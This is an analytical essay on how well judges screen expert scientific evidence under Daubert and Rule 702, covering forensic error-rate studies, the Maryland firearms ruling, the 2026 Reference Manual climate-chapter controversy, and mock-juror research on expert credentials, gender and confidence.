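The Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal civil suits for damages, and critics say strict screening lets judges decide those suits themselves. Debrosse and Patterson report that opponents of the 2023 amendment called it a licence for judges to usurp the jury's fact-finding, although the two think the text, read correctly, gives judges no new power. The critics can point to cases that ended before trial because a judge excluded the experts. Engilis lost his only expert on specific causation and never reached a jury, and a single ruling on the Tylenol experts disposed of some 550 cases. Both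 times, a judge without medical training faulted a physician's reasoning. The critics argue that if the weakness was as plain as the judge thought, a cross-examiner could have shown it to the jury.

The committee replied in its 2023 note that jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes further than the methods allow. If so, hearing those methods attacked in open court may not help them. A judge has no more scientific training than jurors do, but she can read the full reports and the studies, hold a hearing, consult a reference manual and take weeks to decide. Unlike a jury, she also normally gives reasons that an appeals court can check, as the Second Circuit did line by line in *Rutledge*.

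Defenders of screening also point out that the proponent does not have to prove the expert is right. The official notes describe reliability as a lower standard than correctness, so a judge may have to admit two experts who contradict each other and let the jury choose between them.

This reply works well when a judge can see the flaw without specialist training. Schneider did not know whether his patient was obese, and a licence that disclaims a royalty rate is poor evidence of agreement to that rate. A judge who excludes such an opinion is checking whether it has a foundation, and there is little for a jury to weigh. The reply is much weaker when scientists disagree about how to read the evidence. The Tylenol judge wrote a long and careful opinion, but the appeals court still found that she had replaced the epidemiologists' criteria with her own. In a footnote, the appeals judges told trial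 courts to take a "hard look" at an expert's reliability without deciding whether the expert is correct, and admitted that this is "easier said than done".

The argument also looks different in criminal cases. In civil suits, excluding an expert usually hurts the plaintiff, so plaintiffs' lawyers tend to defend the jury's role and corporate defendants the judge's. In a prosecution, an expert who claims an error rate of zero generally testifies for the government, so strict screening protects the accused. The jury's right to hear that expert is a poor reason for admitting him if jurors cannot discover that the claim is false. But the same reasoning gives the judge a duty to discover it, and the rules depend on her being able to.

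## How well judges screen expert evidence

Few judges have the training to spot a false claim about an error rate on their own. Only about 7 per cent of federal judges hold an undergraduate degree in science or technology. The journal article *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* points out that some judges have handled similar evidence before or can ask their law clerks for help.

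### What judges understand about method

Soon after *Daubert*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 state court judges, mainly by telephone (*Asking the gatekeepers*, 2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, including those in states that had kept *Frye*. But when asked what the *Daubert* factors meant and how they would apply them, only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether any possible observation could prove a theory wrong) and only 4 per cent of error rate. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the only factor that doesn't require understanding the science.

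A judge who cannot explain falsifiability over the telephone might still notice that a particular study is bad. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this by asking judges to rule on a piece of research in a sexual harassment suit. A psychologist planned to testify about her own experiment on whether sexually suggestive material changes how men treat women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the experiment. Others read a version with one of three planted flaws:

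- it had no control group;
- it had a confound, meaning that the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result;
- the experimenter's expectations could have influenced how the men behaved.

The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

Only 17 per cent of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and they were no more likely to admit the sound study than the flawed ones. Peer review did not affect their decisions either.

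Judges with scientific training did somewhat better than untrained judges, rating the sound study higher and the confounded study lower. Training made no difference to ratings of the study without a control group or the one open to the experimenter's influence. Judges were also more willing to admit the testimony if they thought that jurors could evaluate science and that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose any flaws, so some were in effect relying on these later safeguards for part of the screening.

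Margaret Kovera, one of the two researchers, describes a 2019 follow-up in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. This time the expert had used either a reliable or an unreliable intelligence test, and judges were likely to admit the testimony in both cases.

Real judges read briefs from both sides, not just a written summary, and a good lawyer will point out a missing control group. But lawyers may not help judges much in telling good research from bad. When Kovera's team showed lawyers the harassment materials, 95 per cent said they would move to exclude the psychologist. The quality of her study made no difference, so a judge who receives such a motion learns only that the testimony hurts the side that filed it.

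### Whether Daubert changed what happens in court

If judges cannot use the *Daubert* factors, the choice between *Daubert* and *Frye* may not matter. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, studied defendants' behaviour to find out. When the parties to an injury suit come from different states, the defendant can often move ("remove") the case from state court to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. A defendant who thinks *Daubert* is stricter has a reason to remove a case from a *Frye* state's courts. If the state then adopts *Daubert*, that reason disappears and removals should fall.

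Connecticut switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in May 1997, while nearby New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon divided the number of injury cases removed each year by the number filed in state court, and compared Connecticut with five counties in and around New York City. Averaging their yearly figures for the three years before 1997 and the three years after gives the following rates:

| | 1994–1996 | 1998–2000 | Change |
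|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (switched to *Daubert*) | 0.31% | 0.30% | −0.01 points |
| Eastern New York (kept *Frye*) | 0.57% | 0.71% | +0.14 points |

Connecticut's rate therefore fell by about 0.15 percentage points relative to New York's. One would expect a drop if *Daubert* were stricter, but with so few yearly figures it was not statistically significant. Cheng and Yoon extended the comparison to sixteen states. Adopting *Daubert* lowered the removal rate by an estimated 0.005 points (p = 0.95), and they concluded that the choice of test made no practical difference.

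The estimate is close to zero but imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to +0.17 points, and Connecticut's removal rate was only about 0.3 per cent, so the study could easily have missed an effect that mattered in a state with a rate that low.

Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, reanalyzed the same sources, which covered about four million cases from 1990 to 2000, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that removals from *Frye* states rose after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*, then fell in states that adopted it themselves. They argued that Cheng and Yoon had miscalculated the removal rates and included data that hid the effect. When Jurs and DeVito used what they considered the correct set of cases, the drop in Connecticut was statistically significant.

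The reanalysis is more convincing, partly because the original Connecticut figures already suggested the same conclusion. However, removal rates reflect only what defence lawyers believe about the two courts. They cannot show whether the experts federal judges exclude are the unreliable ones.

Court opinions also suggest that federal judges became stricter in civil cases. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill read 399 federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999. According to *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a survey of how judges handle experts, they found that reliability was an issue in 68 to 71 per cent of challenges in the four years before *Daubert* and in 76 to 89 per cent in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable. Dixon and Gill warned that they could not tell whether the extra scrutiny led to better decisions.

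### How often judges apply the standard of proof

Supporters of the 2023 amendment relied on a count by Jackson and Trask (2021), in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, as evidence that judges were ignoring the preponderance standard. Jackson and Trask worked for Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations, law firms and defence lawyers that was campaigning for the change. Its members usually benefit when a judge excludes an expert.

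Jackson and Trask reviewed all 1,059 federal trial court rulings they could find from 2020 that admitted or excluded an expert under Rule 702. In 65 per cent of them, the judge did not mention the preponderance standard. In 13 per cent, the judge described the rule as favouring admission, and 6 per cent of the opinions contained both that presumption and the preponderance standard, which it contradicts. Judges within the same district disagreed in 57 of the 93 districts, and in one New York lawsuit two judges stated different standards for experts.

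The count is easy to check, but it only measures what judges wrote. A judge can apply a standard without naming it, and one who recites the wrong standard can still exclude bad testimony. In a New Jersey case on Jackson and Trask's list, the judge wrote that he had to err on the side of admission, then excluded the witness for offering "little more than inadmissible wool gathering". The figures show that judges were inconsistent about the law, but not how many unreliable experts reached a jury as a result.

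The evidence on what has happened since December 2023 is weaker still, because it consists largely of rulings that lawyers selected. For example, Mickus (2024) drew the ten themes in *Amended F.R.E. 702* from the first year of decisions while co-chairing the coalition's committee on the rule. Selected rulings can show that some courts have changed their language, but not whether judges exclude a larger share of experts.

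A full count of exclusions before and after the amendment would help, though it would be hard to interpret. If judges become stricter, lawyers will stop offering their weakest experts and will challenge more of their opponents' experts, including some good ones. Both changes lower the share of challenges that succeed, so that share could stay the same even if judges became much stricter.

### Forensic science as the main test

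Forensic science provides a better test of how well judges screen evidence, because outside scientists have examined the same methods that judges were admitting. In a 2009 report requested by Congress, a National Academies committee concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source with a high degree of certainty. Examiners had been making such links in court for decades by comparing fingerprints, bullets, hairs and bite marks. The committee called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem.

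In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) said that validating methods in which an examiner decides by eye whether two marks match required "black-box" studies, because nobody can check the examiner's reasoning step by step. In these studies, many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes.

For firearms, PCAST found only one suitable study. Researchers at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa had sent test-fired cartridge cases to 218 examiners, who had to decide whether pairs of them came from the same gun. The examiners made 2,178 comparisons in which the guns were different. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called the other 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, because a jury normally hears about an error rate when an examiner has declared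 a match. The false-positive rate was then

22 ÷ (22 + 1,421) = 1.5 per cent, or about 1 in 66.

The true rate could be higher, because a study of this size might have turned up few errors by luck. PCAST therefore also gave an upper 95 per cent confidence bound of 2.2 per cent, or 1 in 46. If examiners made mistakes that often, a study of this size would turn up 22 or fewer only about one time in twenty.

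Both figures depend on how one treats the inconclusive answers. Counting them as correct lowers the error rate to 1.0 per cent. Critics of the method argue that some of them should count as mistakes, because the guns were different and the examiner failed to see it. The average also does not show how much examiners differed. Five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 errors.

PCAST decided that one study was not enough to validate firearms comparison. It accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but warned that the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. It found no adequate support for bite-mark comparison. The Department of Justice declined to follow PCAST's recommendations on admissibility and later objected that the advisers had set arbitrary requirements for studies and ignored other research.

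Hair comparison shows what can happen when nobody measures the error rate. An examiner compares two hairs under a microscope and decides whether they could have come from the same person. In 2015 the FBI published the first results of a review of its examiners' past testimony, which it was carrying out with the Justice Department and two defence organisations. Examiners had given testimony that helped the prosecution in 268 trials, and in 257 of them (96 per cent) they had claimed more than the science could support. Courts had sentenced defendants to death in at least 35 of the 268 trials. The examiners had made such errors in 33 of these cases, and nine of the 33 defendants had already been executed.

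These figures count overstatements, not wrongful convictions. Many of the defendants may have been guilty, but some were not. Santae Tribble spent 28 years in prison for killing a taxi driver in Washington, D.C. An FBI examiner had testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched his, and the prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in ten million that it was someone else's. In 2012 DNA tests showed that none of the hairs was Tribble's and that one had come from a dog.

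### The Maryland firearms ruling

Kobina Abruquah stood trial in Maryland for shooting his housemate. A firearms examiner told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from the scene had been fired from Abruquah's revolver. The jury convicted him of murder. While his appeals continued, Maryland replaced *Frye* with the *Daubert* standard. A judge reconsidered the testimony under the new standard and again found it admissible.

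In June 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland reversed that ruling 4–3 and ordered a new trial. The majority examined the error-rate studies in detail, including a newer one in which researchers sent some examiners the same items twice. When the items came from different guns, examiners repeated their own earlier answer only about two-thirds of the time, and a second examiner agreed with the first only about a third of the time. Many of these disagreements were between "inconclusive" and "different gun", so not all were serious errors, but they showed how much the answer depended on the examiner.

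The majority accepted that examiners can reliably tell whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun. But it found what *Joiner* called an analytical gap between a finding of consistency and the claim that this gun and no other fired the bullet. On a retrial, the examiner could still testify, but only that the marks were consistent with the gun. The dissenters would have deferred to the trial judge, who had held a long hearing and heard experts from both sides.

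The ruling applied the fourth requirement of Rule 702, that an expert's opinion must stay within what the method can support. The federal amendment made that requirement explicit six months later. Oregon's Court of Appeals went further in 2025, holding that prosecutors had not shown the usual method of firearms comparison to be scientifically valid. Most courts still admit firearms comparison testimony, often on condition that the examiner doesn't claim certainty.

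### Why courts kept admitting weak methods

A judge ruling on fingerprint or firearms evidence usually starts with what other courts have done. Courts have admitted both for about a century, so she will find many decisions in favour. Most of the early ones were made before anyone had measured an error rate, and many later ones simply cite them. The judges' agreement therefore has the same weakness that Goldman identified in agreement among experts who follow one another.

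Many judges never have to screen expert evidence, because the defence does not object. Most criminal defendants depend on appointed lawyers with little money for experts of their own. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, describes "a vicious cycle" in Fancy Comma's *Are Judges Gatekeepers of Science in the Courts?* (2024). Lawyers don't spend scarce resources on challenges they expect to lose, and there is little pressure to bring them until appeals courts start reversing trial judges. Appeals courts seldom do so, partly because they defer to trial judges on these rulings and partly because they will uphold a conviction despite an error if the other evidence was strong enough.

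Judges may also overestimate the accuracy of forensic methods. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, describes a survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. An earlier summary, CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), reports that the judges on average seemed to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though less than laypeople, lawyers and some forensic practitioners do. None reported more than a week of training in forensic science. These judges had chosen to take courses, so others may know less.

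Koehler (2019) considers the *Daubert* factors sensible but vague, because a judge has no way to tell when an error rate is low enough. He advises judges to look to the broader scientific community. The California Supreme Court did something similar with voiceprints in 1976, and this approach would have helped in firearms cases, where statisticians and research psychologists have been much more critical than examiners. A judge who followed this advice when applying the reliability test would rely heavily on a form of general acceptance, as the judges Gatowski surveyed already did.

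### Civil and criminal cases

Rule 702 has the same wording in civil and criminal cases, but judges seem to apply it differently. In 2000 the law professor Michael Risinger reported that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's experts. Prosecutors usually won their challenges to defence experts.

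Groscup and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, examined 693 appeals decisions in criminal cases from 1988 to 1999. They found no significant change in how often courts admitted expert testimony after *Daubert*, whereas Dixon and Gill found that judges in civil cases became stricter over much the same period. Legal scholars have long complained about this difference, as *A Tale of Two Dauberts* (2020) documents. Until 2022, Georgia law applied the *Daubert* standard only to civil cases.

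Part of the difference could be justified. Prosecutors often rely on routine drug chemistry and DNA analysis, which should survive a challenge, while plaintiffs in toxic-exposure cases often depend on new and disputed theories about causation. But this cannot explain why courts admitted testimony about hair for decades. Unequal resources are a more likely explanation. A drug company facing hundreds of claims can pay epidemiologists to challenge the plaintiffs' studies, while a public defender may struggle to fund one expert. Judges may also be reluctant to exclude evidence when doing so could free someone they believe is guilty.

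Screening is therefore weakest in criminal cases, where a mistake can lead to imprisonment or execution and the jury is supposed to convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### What jurors infer from admission

Screening can also make the evidence that gets through more persuasive. N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks tested this in 2009 with experiments on what they called the gatekeeper effect. Participants tended to assume that a judge had checked the quality of scientific evidence before letting a jury hear it, and they found the same evidence more convincing when it came with that implied approval. This happened even when the judge did not praise the expert or use the word "expert".

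How much jurors should infer from admission depends on how well the judge distinguishes good evidence from bad. By the same reasoning that Goldman used for endorsements, learning that a judge admitted an opinion should multiply the odds that it is sound by

P(judge admits it, if it is sound) ÷ P(judge admits it, if it is unsound).

If a judge admits 90 per cent of sound opinions and 30 per cent of unsound ones, sound opinions are three times as likely to be admitted, and jurors would be right to trust admitted testimony more. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, the quality of the study had no effect on admission, so the two rates were about equal and jurors could have learned nothing about quality from the judge's decision to admit. Judges with good briefs probably do better in real civil cases. But a juror who hears an unchallenged firearms examiner may well assume that the judge has tested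 the method, when no one has asked the judge to do so.

If jurors treat admission as a sign of quality, they will give doubtful testimony more weight because a judge admitted it. This complicates the usual defence of lenient screening, which is that the jury can discount a weak expert.

### Training and the Reference Manual

The evidence that better training helps judges screen expert evidence is modest. In Kovera and McAuliff's study, scientific training helped judges notice a confound but not a missing control group. The judges in the CSAFE survey wanted more training, especially in the fields they already considered most reliable, such as DNA and toxicology, which are probably not the fields where they need it most. *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (2025), a law journal article, proposes instead that courts send expert reports out for peer review.

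Most federal judges get scientific help mainly from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which has chapters on subjects such as statistics, epidemiology and DNA. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, first published the manual in 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies. Gertner told Eos, in *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), that as a judge she used it to supplement, and sometimes to replace, what the lawyers were telling her.

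The fourth edition, the first in almost fifteen years, appeared on 31 December 2025 with new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science. Judges might consult the climate chapter in cases where cities and counties are suing oil companies over climate change. Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general asked the Center on 29 January 2026 to withdraw the chapter, which they considered advocacy. Eight days later the Center's director replied in a single sentence that the Center had omitted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

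The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their website. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that they took it down in August, after President Donald Trump threatened their funding over educational material about climate change. The Academies announced an independent review of how they had produced the chapter and said the validity of climate science was not in question.

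Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, work with a climate law centre at Columbia University. In February they published a rebuttal, *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* (Wentz and Horton, 2026). The president of the National Academy of Sciences also defended the chapter at first, pointing out that judges and scientists had overseen it and that a separate group had reviewed it anonymously. Many other contributors to the manual objected to the chapter's removal.

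*"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) makes the most specific criticism. It alleges that more than 40 per cent of the chapter's sections on linking extreme weather to climate change came, word for word or lightly reworded, from a 2020 article led by Michael Burger. Burger directs the Columbia centre and is counsel to a law firm that represents many of the local governments suing oil companies. In September 2026 the staff of the Republican-majority House Judiciary Committee published an interim report attacking the chapter and a programme that teaches judges about climate science.

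The chapter can be accurate and still have this problem. Judges use the manual because they cannot check the science themselves, so they need to know whether its authors have ties to one side of a lawsuit, just as jurors need to know who is paying an expert. The Center could have answered this criticism by disclosing Burger's role or asking someone else to write those sections, and judges would still have had the rest of the chapter. Instead, it removed all 90 pages within eight days of a complaint from elected officials and gave no scientific reasons. Some of the states behind the complaint had also asked Congress to investigate the Center and consider cutting its funding. Judges who consult the manual on other contested subjects now have less reason to assume that scientists alone decided what it contains.

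## How credentials, complexity and confidence sway jurors

Jurors have no reference manual to consult when they hear expert testimony, and they usually cannot take their time reading the studies behind it. Psychologists who study how jurors handle this have mostly used a theory from general research on persuasion.

### Two routes to persuasion

In the 1980s the psychologist Shelly Chaiken, and separately Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, proposed that a message can persuade people by two routes. A listener on the central, or systematic, route examines the arguments, and good ones persuade her more than bad ones. A listener on the peripheral, or heuristic, route relies on a shortcut, such as the speaker's reputation or looks, or the number of arguments. A feature of the speaker that works as a shortcut is called a source cue.

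Listeners need both motivation and ability to take the central route. In a 1981 experiment on motivation, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague had people listen to a case for compulsory final-year examinations. Some participants thought a national commission on higher education had prepared it, and others thought a high-school class had. When the issue had little personal relevance, the commission persuaded participants much more than the class did. When the issue mattered to them, the source made no difference and they responded to the quality of the arguments.

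Jurors presumably want to reach the right verdict, so they are more likely to lack the ability to evaluate testimony than the motivation. In 1991, Ratneshwar and Chaiken gave people a message that was either easy or very hard to understand. Those who got the easy version considered what it said, while those who got the hard one relied on how expert the source seemed. The theory therefore predicts that an expert's credentials will matter most when jurors cannot follow the testimony. In *Juries Judging Science*, a review of research on juries, Hans (2025) similarly warns that although trials are set up to encourage slow, deliberate thinking, jurors may fall back on intuition and superficial cues when testimony confuses them.

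Courtroom experts differ from the speakers in these experiments, though. In one study, the "complex" message was a simple one with its sentences shuffled so that it made no sense, whereas expert testimony makes sense at least to other experts. The experiments also compared a national commission with a high-school class, a wider gap in expertise than jurors would likely see between opposing experts.

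### A PCB trial on videotape

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested the prediction under more realistic conditions with 54 mock jurors, research participants who hear a simulated trial and give a verdict or ratings. They were adults from the Princeton area, aged 22 to 75, and a third had served on a real jury. Each watched a one-hour video of a fictional lawsuit in which a worker, Mark Stevens, blamed his cancer on PCBs, much as Robert Joiner had. The defence admitted that Stevens had been exposed to PCBs, so the only dispute was whether they had caused his cancer. All the evidence on that question came from two professors, Thomas Fallon for Stevens and William Campbell for the company.

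The researchers filmed four versions of Fallon's testimony, combining two levels of complexity with two levels of credentials:

- In the plain version, Fallon said that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice. In the complex version he spoke of "tumor induction" and "hepatomegalocytosis". The two versions were about equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information.
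- With strong credentials, Fallon had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similar one, edited a biology journal and had published 45 articles on cancer. With moderate credentials, he had studied at little-known institutions, worked at a large state university and had published far less.

Campbell always had strong credentials and used complex language. There was no cross-examination. The mock jurors voted individually, without discussing the case, and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness.

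| Fallon's language | Fallon's credentials | Mock jurors | Verdicts for Stevens | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Moderate | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Moderate | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped Fallon when his language was complex. When he used plain language, he did somewhat better with moderate credentials, but that difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts this pattern, and researchers have cited the experiment ever since.

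The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. In groups of 12 and 16, 91 and 64 per cent are about 11 and 10 people. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this comparison, using Fisher's exact test, but that test gives about 0.18 for those counts, meaning that a gap that large would appear nearly one time in five even if credentials made no difference. The probability estimates support the theory better because they record how convinced each person was, not just which side she chose. In those estimates, the effect of credentials clearly depended on the complexity of the language (p < 0.001).

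Other results fit the theory less well. When Fallon was presented as distinguished, he was far more convincing with jargon than with plain words, although the content was the same. If plain language only helped jurors follow the argument, it should not have made him so much less convincing. The researchers speculated that people expect an eminent professor to sound technical and react badly when he does not. The mock jurors also answered about seven out of ten factual questions correctly, with no differences between the groups, so there is no direct evidence that those who heard the jargon understood less. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference in understanding.

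Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors relied mainly on content when the testimony was plain. Their experiment could not establish this, because Fallon's reasoning was equally good in every version. It showed only that his credentials did not help him when he testified plainly. To test whether jurors weighed his argument, the researchers also needed a version with bad reasoning.

### Highly paid and frequent witnesses

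Joel Cooper later studied cues that count against an expert. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments on experts' fees and how often they testify. In the first, mock jurors in a civil case heard complex scientific testimony from an expert whose fee and credentials varied. In the second, every expert had strong credentials, and the researchers varied the fee and the number of times he had testified before. When an expert was highly paid and testified frequently, the mock jurors saw him as a "hired gun" and neither liked nor believed him.

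The third experiment compared plain and complex testimony. The hired-gun effect was most likely to appear when the testimony was complex, as the two-route theory predicts.

But a juror who pays more attention to an expert's fee when testimony is hard to follow may be sensible rather than lazy. Goldman counted experts' interests among the few kinds of evidence that a novice can use. A juror who can't follow the reasoning depends more on the expert's honesty, so she has more reason to care who is paying him.

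An expert's fee is still a crude guide to reliability. Some experts testify often because they will say whatever a client needs, and others because they explain things well. In a 2002 survey of 488 adults, Marcus Boccaccini and Stanley Brodsky found that people were most willing to believe an expert from their own community who treated patients, had testified for both sides and took no fee. Few experts on either side of a case like Joiner's would fit that description.

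### The expert's gender

An expert's gender has no bearing on whether an opinion is sound, so any effect it has on jurors is harder to defend. In 2005 Regina Schuller, Deborah Terry and Blake McKimmie asked mock jurors to set damages in a price-fixing case where the court had already established liability. The expert was either a man or a woman and testified in either complex or simple terms.

When the testimony was complex, people awarded higher damages if they had heard the male expert. When it was simple, they rated the effect of the price-fixing as greater if they had heard the female expert. *Women as Expert Witnesses* (Neal, 2014), a review of this research, reports that people who heard the woman's simple testimony also awarded higher damages, but *Juror Perceptions of Women as Expert Witnesses* (Bate, 2016) notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

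The first result fits the idea that people use gender as a shortcut when they can't follow an argument. The second is harder to explain. Perhaps people who could follow the testimony noticed they might be biased against a woman and overcorrected. Or perhaps they expected women to use simpler language and were more comfortable when the witness did.

The effect of an expert's gender also depends on the subject of the case. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a male expert was more persuasive than a female expert about price-fixing in the supply of crushed rock for roads, but there was no significant difference when the product was cotton for women's clothing. Neal found no consistent advantage for either sex across the research. Several experiments showed no difference, and in another, testimony from a female automobile engineer led to higher damages than testimony from a male one. Gender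 affected credibility ratings more often than verdicts. It also affected damages more readily than verdicts, possibly because jurors can adjust a sum slightly but must vote either guilty or not guilty.

### Whether the most confident expert wins

Trial lawyers often assume that jurors believe the most confident witness. In one survey, judges and lawyers said they preferred experts who were highly confident and reached definite conclusions. The assumption has some support from research on the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a confident speaker is probably right. When Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman asked 56 people to identify suspects in crimes, the more confident participants consistently persuaded their partners to arrest the suspects they had picked.

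Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is reasonable if people show only as much confidence as their knowledge justifies. Partners trying to solve the same problem have little reason to exaggerate. An expert witness has a client, and a lawyer may have coached him, so his confidence is a less reliable sign of what he knows.

Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, tested the effect of confidence in a simulated death-penalty hearing. They showed 299 students a video of a prosecution expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. Two trained actors each played the expert in three ways:

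- with low confidence, he had a quivering voice and awkward posture, stumbled over words and asked the lawyer to repeat questions (94 students);
- with moderate confidence, he spoke clearly at a steady pace and volume and said he was "reasonably certain" (101 students);
- with high confidence, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain" (104 students).

The students rated the expert's credibility on a twenty-item scale. They found the nervous expert much less credible than either of the others (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But they rated the moderately confident expert more credible than the highly confident one (p = 0.013). Researchers had reported a similar pattern in persuasion generally as early as 1971.

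The heuristic explains why the nervous expert did badly, but not why the most emphatic one came second. We cannot tell from these videos whether too much confidence in itself put people off, because the high-confidence expert was also louder and faster and used more absolute wording. In the main experiment, the students did not rate him as significantly more confident than the moderate expert (p = 0.297), but they found him less likeable and less trustworthy. They may have disliked his loud, rapid delivery, or they may have distrusted a man who admitted no doubt about a prediction of violence.

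It is also unclear whether the difference would have changed a sentence. Students who rated the expert more trustworthy and knowledgeable were more willing to recommend death, but Cramer and colleagues did not report whether the recommendations differed between the three versions.

These results give little reason to think that jurors distrusted the forensic examiners who used to claim an error rate of zero. The highly confident expert was only slightly less credible than the moderately confident one, and far more credible than the nervous one. The experiment also did not vary how much confidence the evidence justified, so it cannot show whether jurors penalise an expert for overclaiming.

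### Explanations that feel satisfying

Recent experiments suggest that jurors care less about who the expert is than about how well he explains himself. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, recruited 1,853 people online for three studies based on a real murder case from the 1980s, in which a highway patrol officer was accused of killing a student. Participants read summaries of eleven witnesses' testimony, then a transcript, including cross-examination, in which an expert explained that DNA on the victim's car door handle matched the officer's.

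The researchers varied whether the expert had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. In the first two studies, they also varied whether he had processed the DNA himself or only supervised the laboratory. In the last two, they also varied whether the expert was a man or a woman. Participants gave a verdict and then rated how satisfying they found the explanation on a scale from 1 to 7.

People rated experts with doctorates as slightly more expert, but neither the degree nor gender had a significant effect on verdicts in any of the studies. A guilty verdict was more likely when the expert had personally handled the evidence in the first study, but not in the second. The first study also included an outside researcher who had only reviewed the laboratory's report, and he fared no differently from the other experts with doctorates. This was a weak test of the hired-gun effect, because participants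 weren't told what he earned or which side had hired him.

Satisfaction with the explanation, by contrast, predicted verdicts in all three studies. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.88 in the first study, 1.53 in the second and 1.44 in the third. These figures do not prove that a satisfying explanation persuades people, because participants chose a verdict before rating the explanation. Those who had already decided that the officer was guilty may have rated it more favorably because the expert agreed with them.

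The third study dealt with this problem by varying the explanation itself. Half the participants read a version with the same facts and conclusion, and almost the same length, but in which the expert spoke more casually and hesitantly and kept saying "like". Average satisfaction fell only from 6.06 to 5.67. People who read the hesitant version thought the expert knew less, but they were not significantly less likely to convict.

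Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The better explanation raised ratings of the expert's knowledge, and people who gave higher ratings convicted more often. But the link between ratings and convictions has the same weakness as the earlier figures, since people who believed the officer was guilty may have rated the expert more highly because of that belief. Gittings and colleagues expect that a bigger difference between the explanations would have changed verdicts, which is plausible but untested.

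Describing this as an effect of the message is also a problem, because the two versions contained the same evidence and differed in fluency and confidence, much as the nervous and moderate experts did in the death-penalty videos. A juror who prefers the polished version is responding to delivery, which Goldman warned novices not to mistake for knowledge.

These results contradict the PCB experiment less than they seem to. The expert explained the DNA evidence with as little jargon as possible, and credentials gave Fallon no advantage either when he spoke plainly. A doctorate is also a smaller difference than the combination of prestigious universities, publications and an editorship that separated the two versions of Fallon.

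Experience may impress people more than a degree does. Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, found that a forensic examiner's background and experience strongly and consistently affected how convincing mock jurors found the evidence, while the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Whether the method had been scientifically tested made some difference in online experiments but none in a more realistic jury simulation. Jurors' reliance on experience is worrying because examiners can use a method such as hair comparison for decades without learning how often they are wrong.

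### Real jurors and simulated trials

Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and used their answers to build a model of how jurors judge both the expert and the testimony. In an earlier survey of people involved in civil trials, jurors said they particularly valued experts who explained technical matters simply and avoided jargon. By contrast, the distinguished Fallon was most persuasive when his testimony was hardest to understand.

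Both could be true, because people often don't know what influenced them. A juror can truthfully say she likes clear testimony and still be impressed by "hepatomegalocytosis". She is also unlikely to tell an interviewer she trusted a witness because he was a man, even if she realises it. Interviews can show what jurors notice and how they justify their decisions, but only an experiment can show whether changing one feature of an expert changes the verdict.

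The experiments have their own weaknesses. The participants in the confidence study were psychology students with an average age of 19, and only eight of the 299 had served on a jury. They watched a single witness, whereas real jurors may listen to several experts over days or weeks and hear the other side attack each of them. Participants in most of the experiments did not deliberate, though discussion could correct a bad first impression or reinforce it. Neal found only one study of gender that included deliberation, and in that study deliberation made the bias stronger.

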